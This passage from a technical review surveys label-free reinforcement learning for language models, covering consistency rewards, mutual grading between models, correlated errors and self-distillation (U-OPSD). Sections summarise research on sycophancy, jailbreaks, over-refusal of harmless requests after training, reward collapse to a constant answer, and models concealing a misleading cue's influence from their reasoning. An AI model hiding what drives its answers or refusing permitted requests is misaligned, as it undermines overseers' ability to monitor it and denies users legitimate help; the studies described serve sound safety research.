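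where $a$ is the known correct answer and $\lambda$ is 0.5. All four responses form one GRPO group. Suppose that both responses in one pair are right, while in the other pair only the response to the original image is right:

| Response | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, original: right | 1.5 | +0.82 | +0.58 |
| Pair 1, rotated: right | 1.5 | +0.82 | +0.58 |
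| Pair 2, original: right | 1 | 0 | +0.58 |
| Pair 2, rotated: wrong | 0 | −1.63 | −1.73 |

A right answer whose partner failed no longer gets any reinforcement in this example. The pairing is arbitrary, so luck plays a part in each step, but the average effect is clear. If the model is right on the original with probability $p_0$ and on the rotated image with probability $p_1$, the expected reward is

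$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p_0 + p_1) + \lambda p_0 p_1$$

If the model answers correctly with probability $p_0 = 0.9$ on the original image and $p_1 = 0.3$ on the rotated one, a small improvement on the rotated image raises the expected reward by 0.95 times its size, compared with 0.65 times for the same improvement on the original. The bonus therefore rewards improvement more on the weaker view. Two matching wrong answers receive no reward, so the model does not benefit from always answering 0.

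Zou and colleagues separated the effect of the bonus from the effect of seeing rotated images. These are averages over mathematics and logic, general image understanding and resistance to hallucination, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 54.91 |
| Rotated images, no bonus | 55.35 |
| Rotated images, bonus for any agreement | 55.22 |
| Rotated images, bonus only if both answers are right | 57.45 |

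Rotated images alone added little, and a bonus for agreement regardless of correctness added nothing further. (The table in the paper has identical hallucination scores for the last two rows, so one of them may contain a copying error.) The gain from the correct-only bonus is probably smaller than the 2.1 points shown here. When $\lambda$ was changed from 0.5, the average was 56.38 at 0.3 and 56.10 at 0.7, about one point above the run without a bonus.

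The bonus made the models more invariant. On 754 geometry questions, rotation changed Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answer from right to wrong in 65 cases when the model was trained with ordinary GRPO and in 43 cases with ConsistRoll. Changes from wrong to right fell only from 55 to 51. For Qwen3-VL-4B, changes from right to wrong fell from 48 to 22.

Co-rewarding-I and Self-Harmony can't use the correctness condition because it needs an answer key. If a pseudo-label replaced the known answer, two matching wrong answers could again receive the bonus. The filter doesn't need an answer key, and a version for paraphrases could use a plain majority vote for questions that are risky to reword. But a filter that reads only the original question could not have caught the altered version of Sam's problem, because the error is in the rewrite.

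Catching that fault requires comparing the two texts. A separate model could write an equation for each wording, and a program could reject pairs whose equations have different solutions. For the altered version, one equation would contain $-30d$ and the other $+30d$. This check would fail if the model misread the rewrite or if the problem were hard to express as an equation. It would still be better than rejecting every pair on which the trained model's majority answers differ, because that would also remove the faithful paraphrases that expose that model's errors.

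## Is a separately trained model a better source of labels?

A method can also get labels by putting the same question to a different model. Two models with different architectures and training data may make different mistakes, whereas rewording the question or using a slowly updated copy of the same model leaves most of its biases in place. In experiments with small models, pairs that grade each other score about two points higher on average than models that grade themselves, and they train more stably. But different language models make the same errors far more often than they would by chance, and this overlap tends to grow as models improve.

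### Two views of a web page

The idea is two decades older than SimCLR. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) trained two classifiers to find course home pages on university websites. Each classifier used a different view of a page, either the words on it or the words in links to it. Both started with just 12 labelled pages. Then, for 30 rounds, each classifier labelled the new pages it was most confident about, and both trained on the result. Their combined error fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. The page-text classifier improved most, with its error falling from 12.9% to 6.2%, while the link classifier's error fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%.

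Their theory assumes that either view is enough to classify a page, and that the views are conditionally independent: once you know whether a page is a course page, you can't learn anything more about the words in its links from its text. The text classifier's mistakes then act as random noise in the link classifier's training labels, which averages out over many examples. Under these conditions, a first classifier only slightly better than guessing is enough to learn the rest from unlabelled pages, provided the second view's rule can be learned from noisy labels. If the two views are identical, training on the unlabelled pages may not help at all.

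Even then, agreement alone does not identify the right rule. Blum and Mitchell note that four pairs of rules always agree across the two views: the correct pair, its exact reverse, "every page is a course page" and "no page is". The labelled examples initially push the classifiers toward the correct pair. Each classifier also added one positive and three negative pages per round, to match the true proportions. This quota kept the labels from all becoming "no", much as SwAV's even split keeps it from putting every picture in one cluster.

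Later researchers dropped the requirement for two separate views. *Learning From Labeled And Unlabeled Data* describes a method from 2000 in which two different learning algorithms label examples for each other. According to *CURL* (2015), a later analysis showed that co-training can work whenever the two classifiers differ by more than their errors. Two language models answering the same question are a modern case of this.

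### Two models that grade each other

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trains two models that share no weights. Each model answers every question 12 times. Each model's majority answer becomes the pseudo-label for the other, and GRPO updates the two models separately.

Suppose models A and B each answer the train question eight times. A gives the correct answer, 72, twice and 75 six times, while B gives 72 five times and 75 three times. B's majority vote is right, so using it to label A's rollouts gives A's two correct ones an advantage of +1.73. A's vote is wrong, so using it to label B's rollouts gives B's three wrong ones +1.29 and its five correct ones −0.77. Training on these labels makes A more accurate and B less accurate, so whether the exchange helps depends on whether A rises above half correct before B falls below half.

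Yang and colleagues work this out for a single question. Let $p$ be the probability that a model answers correctly, and let $C$ of its $K$ rollouts be correct. One GRPO update changes the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ by an amount proportional to

$$\pm\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}$$

with a plus sign if the pseudo-label is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. The change is largest when the rollouts are evenly split and zero when they all agree. With self-voting, the label is right exactly when most rollouts are right. On average, a model that starts above one half therefore climbs toward 1, and a model that starts below one half sinks toward 0.

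With two models, the other model's vote sets the direction:

$$\frac{dp_A}{dt} = q(p_A)\,\big[2V(p_B)-1\big], \qquad \frac{dp_B}{dt} = q(p_B)\,\big[2V(p_A)-1\big]$$

Here $V(p)$ is the probability that a majority vote is right, and $q(p)$ is a positive speed that is highest at $p = 0.5$. If one model starts above one half and the other below, $p_A$ and $p_B$ move toward each other. When $p_A + p_B = 1$, they move at equal speeds in opposite directions, so the sum stays at 1. If the sum starts above 1, the weaker model crosses one half first, and both then rise to 1. If it starts below 1, the stronger model crosses first, and both fall to 0. This proves the earlier suggestion that when two models swap labels, the answer with more combined support wins.

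In the example in *Co-RL*, model A answers correctly with probability $p_A = 0.9$ and model B with probability $p_B = 0.2$ on half of the questions, and these values are reversed on the other half. Each model is right 55% of the time. If each trains on its own votes, it ends up right on only the half where it started above 0.5. If the models grade each other, $p_A + p_B$ is 1.1 on every question, so both end up right on all of them. With 11 rollouts per model, the weaker model's probability initially rises almost three times as fast as the stronger model's falls, because the stronger model's rollouts nearly all agree and leave little to reinforce. By the time the weaker model reaches 0.5, the stronger one has fallen only to about 0.83.

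The example is a favourable one. The other two rows below use the same formulas with invented starting points:

| $p_A, p_B$ on half the questions | $p_A, p_B$ on the other half | Final accuracy with self-voting | Final accuracy with mutual grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.9 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8 | 50% | 0% |

If both models are strong on the same questions, mutual grading changes nothing. If the probabilities they give the right answer add up to just under 1, mutual grading loses right answers that a model could have kept by grading itself. Yang and colleagues emphasise that mutual grading enlarges the set of starting probabilities from which both models become right. It also enlarges, by the same amount, the set from which both become wrong. If every pair of starting probabilities were equally common, mutual grading and self-grading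 would have the same average accuracy. The gain depends on the models being right more often than not and being weak on different questions.

### What the theory leaves out

The proof treats each question in isolation, but Wilson and colleagues found that almost all of the change in a question's answers comes from the other questions in a large batch. Individual questions will therefore not follow these curves in real training.

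The theory also treats all wrong answers as one, so it is too pessimistic about models that make different errors. Suppose A most often answers 9 to Sam's problem, B most often answers 18, and each gives the correct answer, 6, with a probability of 0.3. Only the correct answer can earn a reward, as with swapped labels for two wordings, yet the theorem predicts that both models become less accurate. The prediction does hold if both models most often answer 9.

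The third assumption is equal learning rates. If the model that starts out right changes faster than its partner, its probability can fall below one half first, even when the two probabilities sum to more than 1. The proof also omits clipping and the distance penalty.

Two phrasings given to one model, as in Co-rewarding-I, satisfy the equal-rates assumption more naturally than two models do, but they fit the rest of the theory less well. Both phrasings use the same weights, so an update for one also changes the answers to the other, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ cannot change independently as the equations require. The two values also tend to start close together, usually on the same side of one half, where swapping labels does not change the outcome. The predicted benefit is largest for pairs like 0.9 and 0.2, and rewording a question should rarely produce such a gap.

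Mutual grading does not rule out collapse either, since two models that answer 0 to everything give each other full rewards. In the earlier sketch of a shared lean toward one answer, each model's lean would now influence the other's. If the models leaned toward different answers, they would weaken each other's leans, but if they leaned toward the same answer, that lean would grow about as fast as under self-voting. Unlike the web-page classifiers, the two models have no quota to keep their labels varied.

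### What Co-RL achieved

The main experiments pair a Qwen model with a Llama model of similar size and train both on the harder problems in MATH. In the full version, Co-RL+, one of the two models receives paraphrased questions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the paraphrases, and in a sample of 300 all of them kept the original answer. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks, three in mathematics, three in programming and one in science:

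| Model | Untrained (%) | Known answers (%) | Majority vote (%) | Best self-reward (%) | Co-RL+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.4 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.0 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 57.9 | 54.9 | 56.7 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 47.1 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 47.7 |

Co-RL+ beats the best self-reward method by 0.8 to 2.0 points, and it has a higher average than training on known answers for all four models. But for Qwen2.5-7B, training on known answers does better on all three mathematics benchmarks, and Co-RL+ has the higher average only because of a seven-point lead on GPQA, which has just 198 questions in the version used here.

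Stability is again a clearer advantage. With plain voting, performance collapsed on Qwen2.5-7B and declined steadily on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By the end of training, the mutually graded versions of both models scored about 22 points higher on MATH-500.

To find out whether diversity explains the gains, Yang and colleagues measured how often the two models' majority votes agreed at the end of training:

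| Source of the labels | Final agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| The model's own vote | 100 (by definition) |
| A separately trained copy of the same model | 79.8 |
| A model from another family | 68.4 |
| A model from another family, with paraphrases for one of the two | 60.4 |

Average accuracy rose at each step, from 47.9% with self-voting to 49.8% with Co-RL+. Across 12 combinations of model and method, lower agreement correlated with larger gains over self-voting (0.88 after adjusting for differences between models). This is suggestive, but the 12 points come from only four models, and the two models in a cross-family pair share one agreement figure. A partner from another family also differs in knowledge and skill, which could explain some of the gains. Disagreement can't be useful in itself, because a partner that answered at random would disagree almost all the time without providing useful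 labels.

The paraphrases lowered agreement by eight points but may have improved accuracy only a little. Qwen2.5-7B averages 58.2% when paired with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in ordinary Co-RL, and 58.3% in Co-RL+.

That pairing is also a case of a weaker model improving a stronger one, since the Llama model scores 44.7% before training and the Qwen model 50.4%. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B with different sources of labels:

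| Source of labels for Qwen2.5-7B | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Its own vote | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, as a one-way teacher | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, with both models learning | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with both models learning | 58.2 |

Letting the weaker model learn too adds 1.6 points, perhaps because its labels improve during training. The smaller model also improves, from 42.1% to 47.8%.

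Co-RL trains two models, so it uses twice the computing power of plain voting on one. For a fairer test, Yang and colleagues trained both models of each pair separately with plain voting and gave every system eight answers per test question, from which a vote picked the final one. The averages cover GSM8K, MATH-500 and AMC:

| System | Plain voting (%) | Co-RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.6 | 65.9 |
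| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 49.8 | 59.9 |
| Both together | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.5 | 63.6 |
| Both together | 69.7 | 72.3 |

Mutual grading scores highest in every row, so extra computing power doesn't explain the gain. However, the ten-point lead for the smaller Llama model is doubtful, because that model's plain-voting version scores 65.7% on GSM8K here and 77.9% in the main results, even though a vote over eight answers should normally help. The other leads range from 0.3 to 3.1 points.

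### How different are the errors?

Yang and colleagues also compared the models' errors before any training, using one answer per model to each of 500 MATH problems. For Qwen2.5-7B:

| Compared with | Exactly one is right (%) | Both give the same wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, sampled again | 19.0 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.2 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.4 | 1.8 |

Taking labels from a model in a different family can increase disagreement and reduce shared mistakes. But much of the disagreement is ordinary sampling noise, since two samples from the same model give different answers on 19% of the problems. A different family also doesn't always reduce shared mistakes. Two samples from Qwen2.5-3B give the same wrong answer on 4.4% of the problems, and Qwen2.5-3B and MiniCPM3-4B, a model from another developer, do so equally often.

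Mathematics suits this approach because there are so many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), four models from different developers all gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems and on none of the 60 problems from two AIME contests. The share was 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, whose questions mostly have ten options. But it was 4.0% on a set of olympiad problems, so the difference isn't purely between mathematics and other subjects.

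Larger surveys found that models' errors overlap strongly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

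Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing a partner from another family may achieve less than expected. They study how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

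In their measurements, which read the models' judgments from internal activations with a simple probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. If both models have error rates of 20%, the formula gives a drop from 9.8% to 8.2% in the share of judgments that both get wrong. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% would reduce the share further, to 6.8%. The measured drop was smaller than the formula's, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. These are true-or-false judgments, where two wrong models necessarily agree, so mixing families should help more in open-ended mathematics.

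A second model's skill may matter as much as its model family. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) reward a model for writing text to which a second, frozen model assigns high probability. This reward also works for questions without a single final answer. When Qwen2.5-0.5B was its own judge, the trained model won 63% of comparisons with the untrained one. It won 70% with a Gemma model as the judge, but that model was also the largest judge, and the smallest Gemma model was among the worst.

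The bigger problem for mutual grading is that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more accurate. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found this trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which compared 130 models. It held even between models from different developers and after correcting for chance agreement. They also trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, in 12 pairings on 15 tasks. The larger model gained less when the two models' predictions were more similar before training (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap). The language models in *Co-RL* have at most 8 billion parameters and are far behind the current best. Stronger models would probably start with higher values of $p_A$ and $p_B$, which helps, but the questions they still get wrong are more likely to be ones on which both give the same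 wrong answer.

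## Does the invariance have to be expressed as a reward?

The invariance does not have to be expressed as a reward. The vision methods compare whole vectors or probability distributions, and several methods for language models do the same. In one recent comparison, a model that learned from its own majority votes by matching probability distributions scored 7 to 11 points higher than the same model trained with self-rewards. But this method also trains the model toward a wrong answer when that answer wins the vote.

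A reward is a sparse signal that carries little information, because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, even if only one contains the mistake. Matching distributions can provide a dense signal, with a separate correction for each token.

### Matching vectors

SimCSE (2021) closely resembles SimCLR but works on text. It runs each sentence through a network twice with dropout, which switches off a different random set of units each time. The two passes produce slightly different vectors, which a contrastive loss treats as a matching pair. Because the wording never changes, there is no risk of a faulty paraphrase. However, the resulting network only produces vectors and can't write an answer.

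Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, match vectors in a model that still writes text. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a family of vision methods that predict one view's vector from another's. The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\, d\big(\mathrm{Pred}(\mathrm{Enc}(v_1)),\ \mathrm{Enc}(v_2)\big)$$

$\mathrm{Enc}$ is the model's internal vector at the last token of a view, $\mathrm{Pred}$ uses the same model with a few extra tokens added, and $d$ is cosine distance. In the main experiments, $v_1$ is an English description of a text-search pattern and $v_2$ is the code for that pattern.

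With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the extra term raised accuracy on this task from 57.3% to 71.5%. On GSM8K the gain was much smaller, from 44.3% to 45.0% for Qwen3-1.7B. The second view in these experiments is the known solution, so the method still needs training data with known solutions. In a separate pretraining experiment, the model learned to predict the vector of one paraphrase from another, and later did better at classifying reviews as positive or negative.

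When Huang and colleagues replaced cosine distance with InfoNCE, which adds negative examples, accuracy fell to 34.4%, well below ordinary fine-tuning. They tried only one setting, so this is weak evidence against negatives in general.

The next-token term appears essential. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) trained an image network and a text network only to predict the vectors of hidden parts of their input, with a slowly updated copy of each network supplying the targets. The text network collapsed on all five samples of training data, while the image network did not.

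Their explanation is that a gap in a text often has several good completions. In "the dog slept on the ...", the missing word could be "sofa" or "lawn". If the two completions are equally likely and have the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the best single prediction under squared error is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which matches neither word and always has an error of 0.5. The network can reduce that error to zero by giving both words the same vector, but then it can no longer tell them apart. A model that predicts probabilities can give each word 50%.

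By the same argument, final answers are good to compare. Sam's problem has many valid derivations but only one correct answer, so a reward for matching answers doesn't force different derivations into one average.

*ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) found that LLM-JEPA kept making errors on examples where the vectors of the description and the code nearly coincided. Adding replay, which trains the model again on stored examples, raised accuracy from 68.8% to 83.7% with the same computing power. Applying the extra loss to current examples instead of stored ones gave 81.2%, so revisiting old examples explains only a small part of the gain.

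Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, propose a related training term based on the assumption that a text's vectors follow a locally straight path. They introduced it to remove the need for paired views, according to *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026).

### Matching predictions across wordings

Researchers trained text classifiers to ignore wording well before anyone used agreement as a reward. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (2019) trained a classifier on a few labelled texts and many unlabelled ones. It made a second version of each unlabelled text by back-translation, which means translating the text into another language and back again (*An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, 2020). The classifier had to label the labelled texts correctly and make similar predictions for both versions of each unlabelled text. With 20 labelled film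 reviews, its error rate was 4.2%, lower than that of the best earlier model trained on 25,000 labelled reviews.

The augmentation has to suit the subject. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) found that back-translation lowered the score on scientific text by 7.5 points compared with using labelled data alone. The translation models had not been trained on scientific writing. On reviews, replacing random words worked at least as well as back-translation.

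*Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2022) removes the labels. Its method, swarm distillation, gives a language model the same example with different wordings of the task. It trains the model's prediction under one wording to match its prediction under another, with stop-gradient on the target. This improved the 3-billion-parameter T0 model on nine of 11 datasets, by up to 10.6 points.

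The method could still collapse to one label for every example. To limit this, Zhou and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and stopped training according to Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

$\bar{P}$ is the share of pairs of wordings that agree, and $\bar{P}_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each label occurs across the whole dataset. Suppose 90% of pairs agree. If two labels are equally common, $\bar{P}_e$ is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 0.8. If one of the two labels makes up 95% of predictions, $\bar{P}_e$ is 0.905 and $\kappa$ is slightly below zero.

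Unlike the rewards in Co-rewarding, kappa therefore takes account of the answers to different questions. It could also help detect the boxed zero without labels. Answers vary widely across mathematics problems, so chance agreement should normally be close to zero, and a sharp rise would suggest that the model has started to repeat one answer.

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, later found, however, that swarm distillation slightly lowered agreement between wordings on the same 11 datasets. Their own method takes a majority vote across wordings, skips examples where no label has more than half the votes, and trains every wording on the winning label. It also pulls the less confident predictions toward the confident ones. The full method raised agreement by 11.6 points and the average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by 8.9. Training on the winning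 label alone raised F1 by 8.4, so pulling the predictions together added little to F1.

### Ignoring flattery and jailbreaks

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses consistency to train models to ignore misleading parts of a prompt. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, and a jailbreak is text designed to make a model answer a harmful request. Each training pair consists of a clean prompt and the same prompt with a wrong suggestion or a jailbreak added.

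They compared two methods. The output-level method records the original model's response to the clean prompt and trains the model to write the same response to the altered prompt. The activation-level method compares the model's internal vectors, called activations, while it reads the two prompts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left\| h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{altered}}) - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big)\right\|^2$$

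Here $h$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$, $\theta_0$ are the original weights, and $\mathrm{sg}$ is stop-gradient. The average covers only the final tokens that both prompts share, because training on all positions was unstable.

Each cell gives percentages for the untrained model, the activation-level method and the output-level method, in that order:

| Model | Resists a wrong suggestion | Gives in to jailbreaks (ClearHarm) | Answers harmless requests that look harmful (WildJailbreak) |
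|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 64.0 / 61.7 | 54.4 / 16.9 / 2.1 | 95.2 / 93.3 / 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 82.4 / 80.0 | 71.3 / 13.5 / 3.5 | 93.3 / 95.2 / 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 73.3 / 74.0 | 88.8 / 72.4 / 33.7 | 98.1 / 100 / 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 80.1 / 79.5 | 76.4 / 56.3 / 11.0 | 97.1 / 100 / 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 86.7 / 89.2 | 67.8 / 52.2 / 2.9 | 98.1 / 95.2 / 73.1 |

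The two methods reduce sycophancy about equally. The output-level method works much better against jailbreaks, but it also makes the models, especially Gemini, refuse more harmless requests. The methods also change the model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, output-level training made the activations for the two prompts less similar, so a model can learn to behave the same way on both prompts without processing them alike.

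These methods have an advantage over paraphrase rewards because researchers know in advance which view to trust. The clean prompt usually gets the better response, and for jailbreaks Irpan and colleagues kept only examples where the model refused the clean request and answered the altered one. Neither of two paraphrases of Sam's problem is known to be more reliable. The targets also come from the original model and stay fixed, which protects against collapse, as stored labels do.

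### U-OPSD: showing the teacher a solution

On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) trains a model on its own rollouts, with a copy of the same model as the teacher. The teacher is given the question and a correct solution, while the student is given only the question and learns to match the teacher's next-token predictions. *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces U-OPSD, which replaces the correct solution with one of the model's own rollouts.

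1. Sample eight rollouts for a question and take a majority vote on the final answer.
2. Skip the question if fewer than half of the eight rollouts give the winning answer. Unfinished rollouts count toward the eight but cannot vote.
3. Choose a rollout that gives the winning answer, normally the longest, as the reference solution $y^+$.
4. Take the rollouts that give a different answer. If there are none, skip the question.
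5. At every token of a disagreeing rollout $y^-$, train the student to match the teacher's prediction for the next token.

The loss for one disagreeing rollout is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y^+, y^-_{<t})\ \Big\|\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^-_{<t})\Big)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $y^-_{<t}$ is the part of the rollout before token $t$. By default the teacher keeps the model's original weights.

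Suppose that six rollouts for the train question give 72 and two give 75, because they write two and a half hours as 2.4. When a wrong rollout reaches "180 ÷ 2.", the student might give the next digit a 60% chance of being 4 and a 40% chance of being 5. The teacher, which has a solution that divides by 2.5, might give 5 a 95% chance. The loss at this token is about 0.70, and lowering it makes the student more likely to write 5. Where the two predictions match, the loss is close to zero. GRPO would instead give every token in the wrong rollout, including those in the correct steps, an advantage of −1.73.

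### How much U-OPSD gains

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. In thinking mode, these models write a long chain of reasoning before answering. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Training | 4B, non-thinking | 8B, non-thinking | 4B, thinking | 8B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.0 | 43.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
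| Known answers, GRPO | 45.9 | 45.4 | 76.4 | 76.9 |
| Known solutions, OPSD | 46.3 | 52.0 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| Majority-vote reward | 41.8 | 43.5 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| Negative-entropy reward | 42.5 | 43.0 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| Self-certainty reward | 42.0 | 43.5 | 76.1 | 76.6 |
| U-OPSD | 49.5 | 54.3 | 77.1 | 78.0 |

In non-thinking mode, U-OPSD gains 8.5 points with the 4B model and 10.7 with the 8B model. It beats the best self-reward by 7.0 and 10.8 points, respectively, and also beats OPSD with known solutions. In thinking mode, its lead over the best self-reward shrinks to about one point.

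The self-rewards barely improve the models here, which makes U-OPSD's large lead harder to interpret. Qwen3-8B stayed at about 27% on AIME 2024 with majority voting, whereas Zuo and colleagues gained nearly 20 points with a model of the same name by training on the test questions. The runs with U-OPSD's setup lasted only 150 steps. The comparison therefore shows that U-OPSD learns faster under these conditions, but the gap might narrow in longer runs or with settings better suited to rewards.

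The lead over OPSD is less certain. Li and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run and have not yet repeated the runs with different random seeds. In their ablations, the default version of U-OPSD scores 57.1% with the 8B model in non-thinking mode. This is 2.8 points more than in the main comparison, a difference larger than the lead over OPSD.

### What the gain depends on

These are ablations with the 8B model in non-thinking mode:

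| Version of U-OPSD | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Default | 57.1 |
| Match only the 100 tokens the teacher finds most likely | 59.0 |
| Score only the token the student wrote | 43.5 |
| Accept an answer with 30% of the votes | 58.6 |
| Accept an answer only with 90% of the votes | 44.4 |
| 12 rollouts per question | 61.8 |
| Slowly updated teacher (decay 0.995) | 59.5 |

The third row tests most directly whether matching distributions matters. This version uses the same teacher but turns its judgment of each written token into a reward, and the entire gain disappears. A low score for the digit 4 only discourages that digit, whereas the full distribution also shows that 5 should replace it.

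The reference solution also has to contain the reasoning. When the teacher saw only the boxed answer, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. The answer alone apparently gives the teacher too little information to correct individual steps.

The result for the 90% threshold is weak evidence about how strict the vote should be. With eight rollouts, only a unanimous vote can reach 90%, and a unanimous vote leaves no disagreeing rollout to train on, so the 44.4% score is effectively another measurement of the untrained model.

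Dense training can also collapse. The default loss heavily penalises the student for giving a low probability to a token to which the teacher gives a high one. With the two distributions swapped in the divergence, responses grew from an average of 2,700 characters at step 25 to 99,000 by step 125, and many repeated one phrase until they reached the length limit. This closely resembles the repetition that confidence rewards cause.

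### A larger crop and a borrowed solution

U-OPSD resembles DINO more closely than the reward methods do. In both, the student learns to match a full probability distribution from a teacher that receives more information. Because the teacher's output is fixed during each update, U-OPSD's loss has the same gradient as DINO's cross-entropy. The slowly updated teacher in the ablations makes the two methods even more similar.

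DINO's teacher gets a larger part of the same photograph than the student does, so its extra information is genuine. U-OPSD's teacher gets a solution that the model wrote and that was chosen by vote, which can be wrong. In a check of 64 training questions, 60 received a pseudo-label, and eight of those labels were wrong.

The error rate among questions that affect training is probably higher than this 13%, because questions with a unanimous vote produce no update and the vote is usually more reliable on those than on contested ones. Li and colleagues did not test how training responds to deliberately corrupted votes.

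U-OPSD also teaches a different kind of invariance. The student, which doesn't see the solution, learns to predict the same tokens as the teacher, which does. Like Co-rewarding-II, U-OPSD doesn't directly teach the model to ignore wording.

### Keeping the weights fixed

*Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement without changing the model's weights. The model answers a question and several rewrites of it, and a vote separates the answers into good and bad examples. The model then compares a good example with a bad one and writes short rules about what to do and what to avoid. These rules become part of the prompt for later questions.

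This raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 39.0% to 44.9%. Rewriting the questions contributed little, since leaving it out lowered accuracy on GSM8K only from 87.5% to 87.1%. The model without any rules scored 82.5%.

### What a dense signal adds

A dense signal adds information about which step to change and what to write instead, but it also constrains more of the response, which isn't always desirable. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that output-level consistency training made models less likely to mention a misleading cue even when the cue still changed their answer. The training target was a response to the clean prompt, which had no cue to mention. Omitting the cue makes its influence harder to detect from the model's reasoning.

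Their alternative goes back to a reward. If the model chooses the suggested answer in a share $p$ of its responses to the altered prompt and a share $p_{\text{ref}}$ of its responses to the clean one, response $i$ earns

$$r_i = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T_i - p)$$

where $T_i$ is 1 if the response chooses the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. With $p = 0.4$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.05$, choosing the suggested answer earns −0.21 and any other choice earns +0.14. The reward ignores the reasoning, so the model remains free to mention the cue.

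This reward reduced sycophancy on cue types not used in training as much as output-level training did for Llama 3.1 8B, and more for GPT OSS 20B. It largely preserved the models' tendency to mention the cue, though GPT OSS 20B mentioned the cue used in training less often. The method needed only 64 training questions but sampled 256 responses for each.

For mathematics without an answer key, the source of the target matters more than how densely the model learns from it. The table compares plain voting with U-OPSD on the train question, where the correct answer is 72:

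| Answers in eight rollouts | Majority-vote reward | U-OPSD |
|---|---|---|
| Six 72, two 75 | Reinforces 72 | Corrects the two wrong rollouts |
| Six 75, two 72 | Reinforces 75 | Pushes the two correct rollouts toward the wrong solution |
| Eight 75 | No update | No update |
| Two 0, six different answers | Reinforces 0 | Skips the question |

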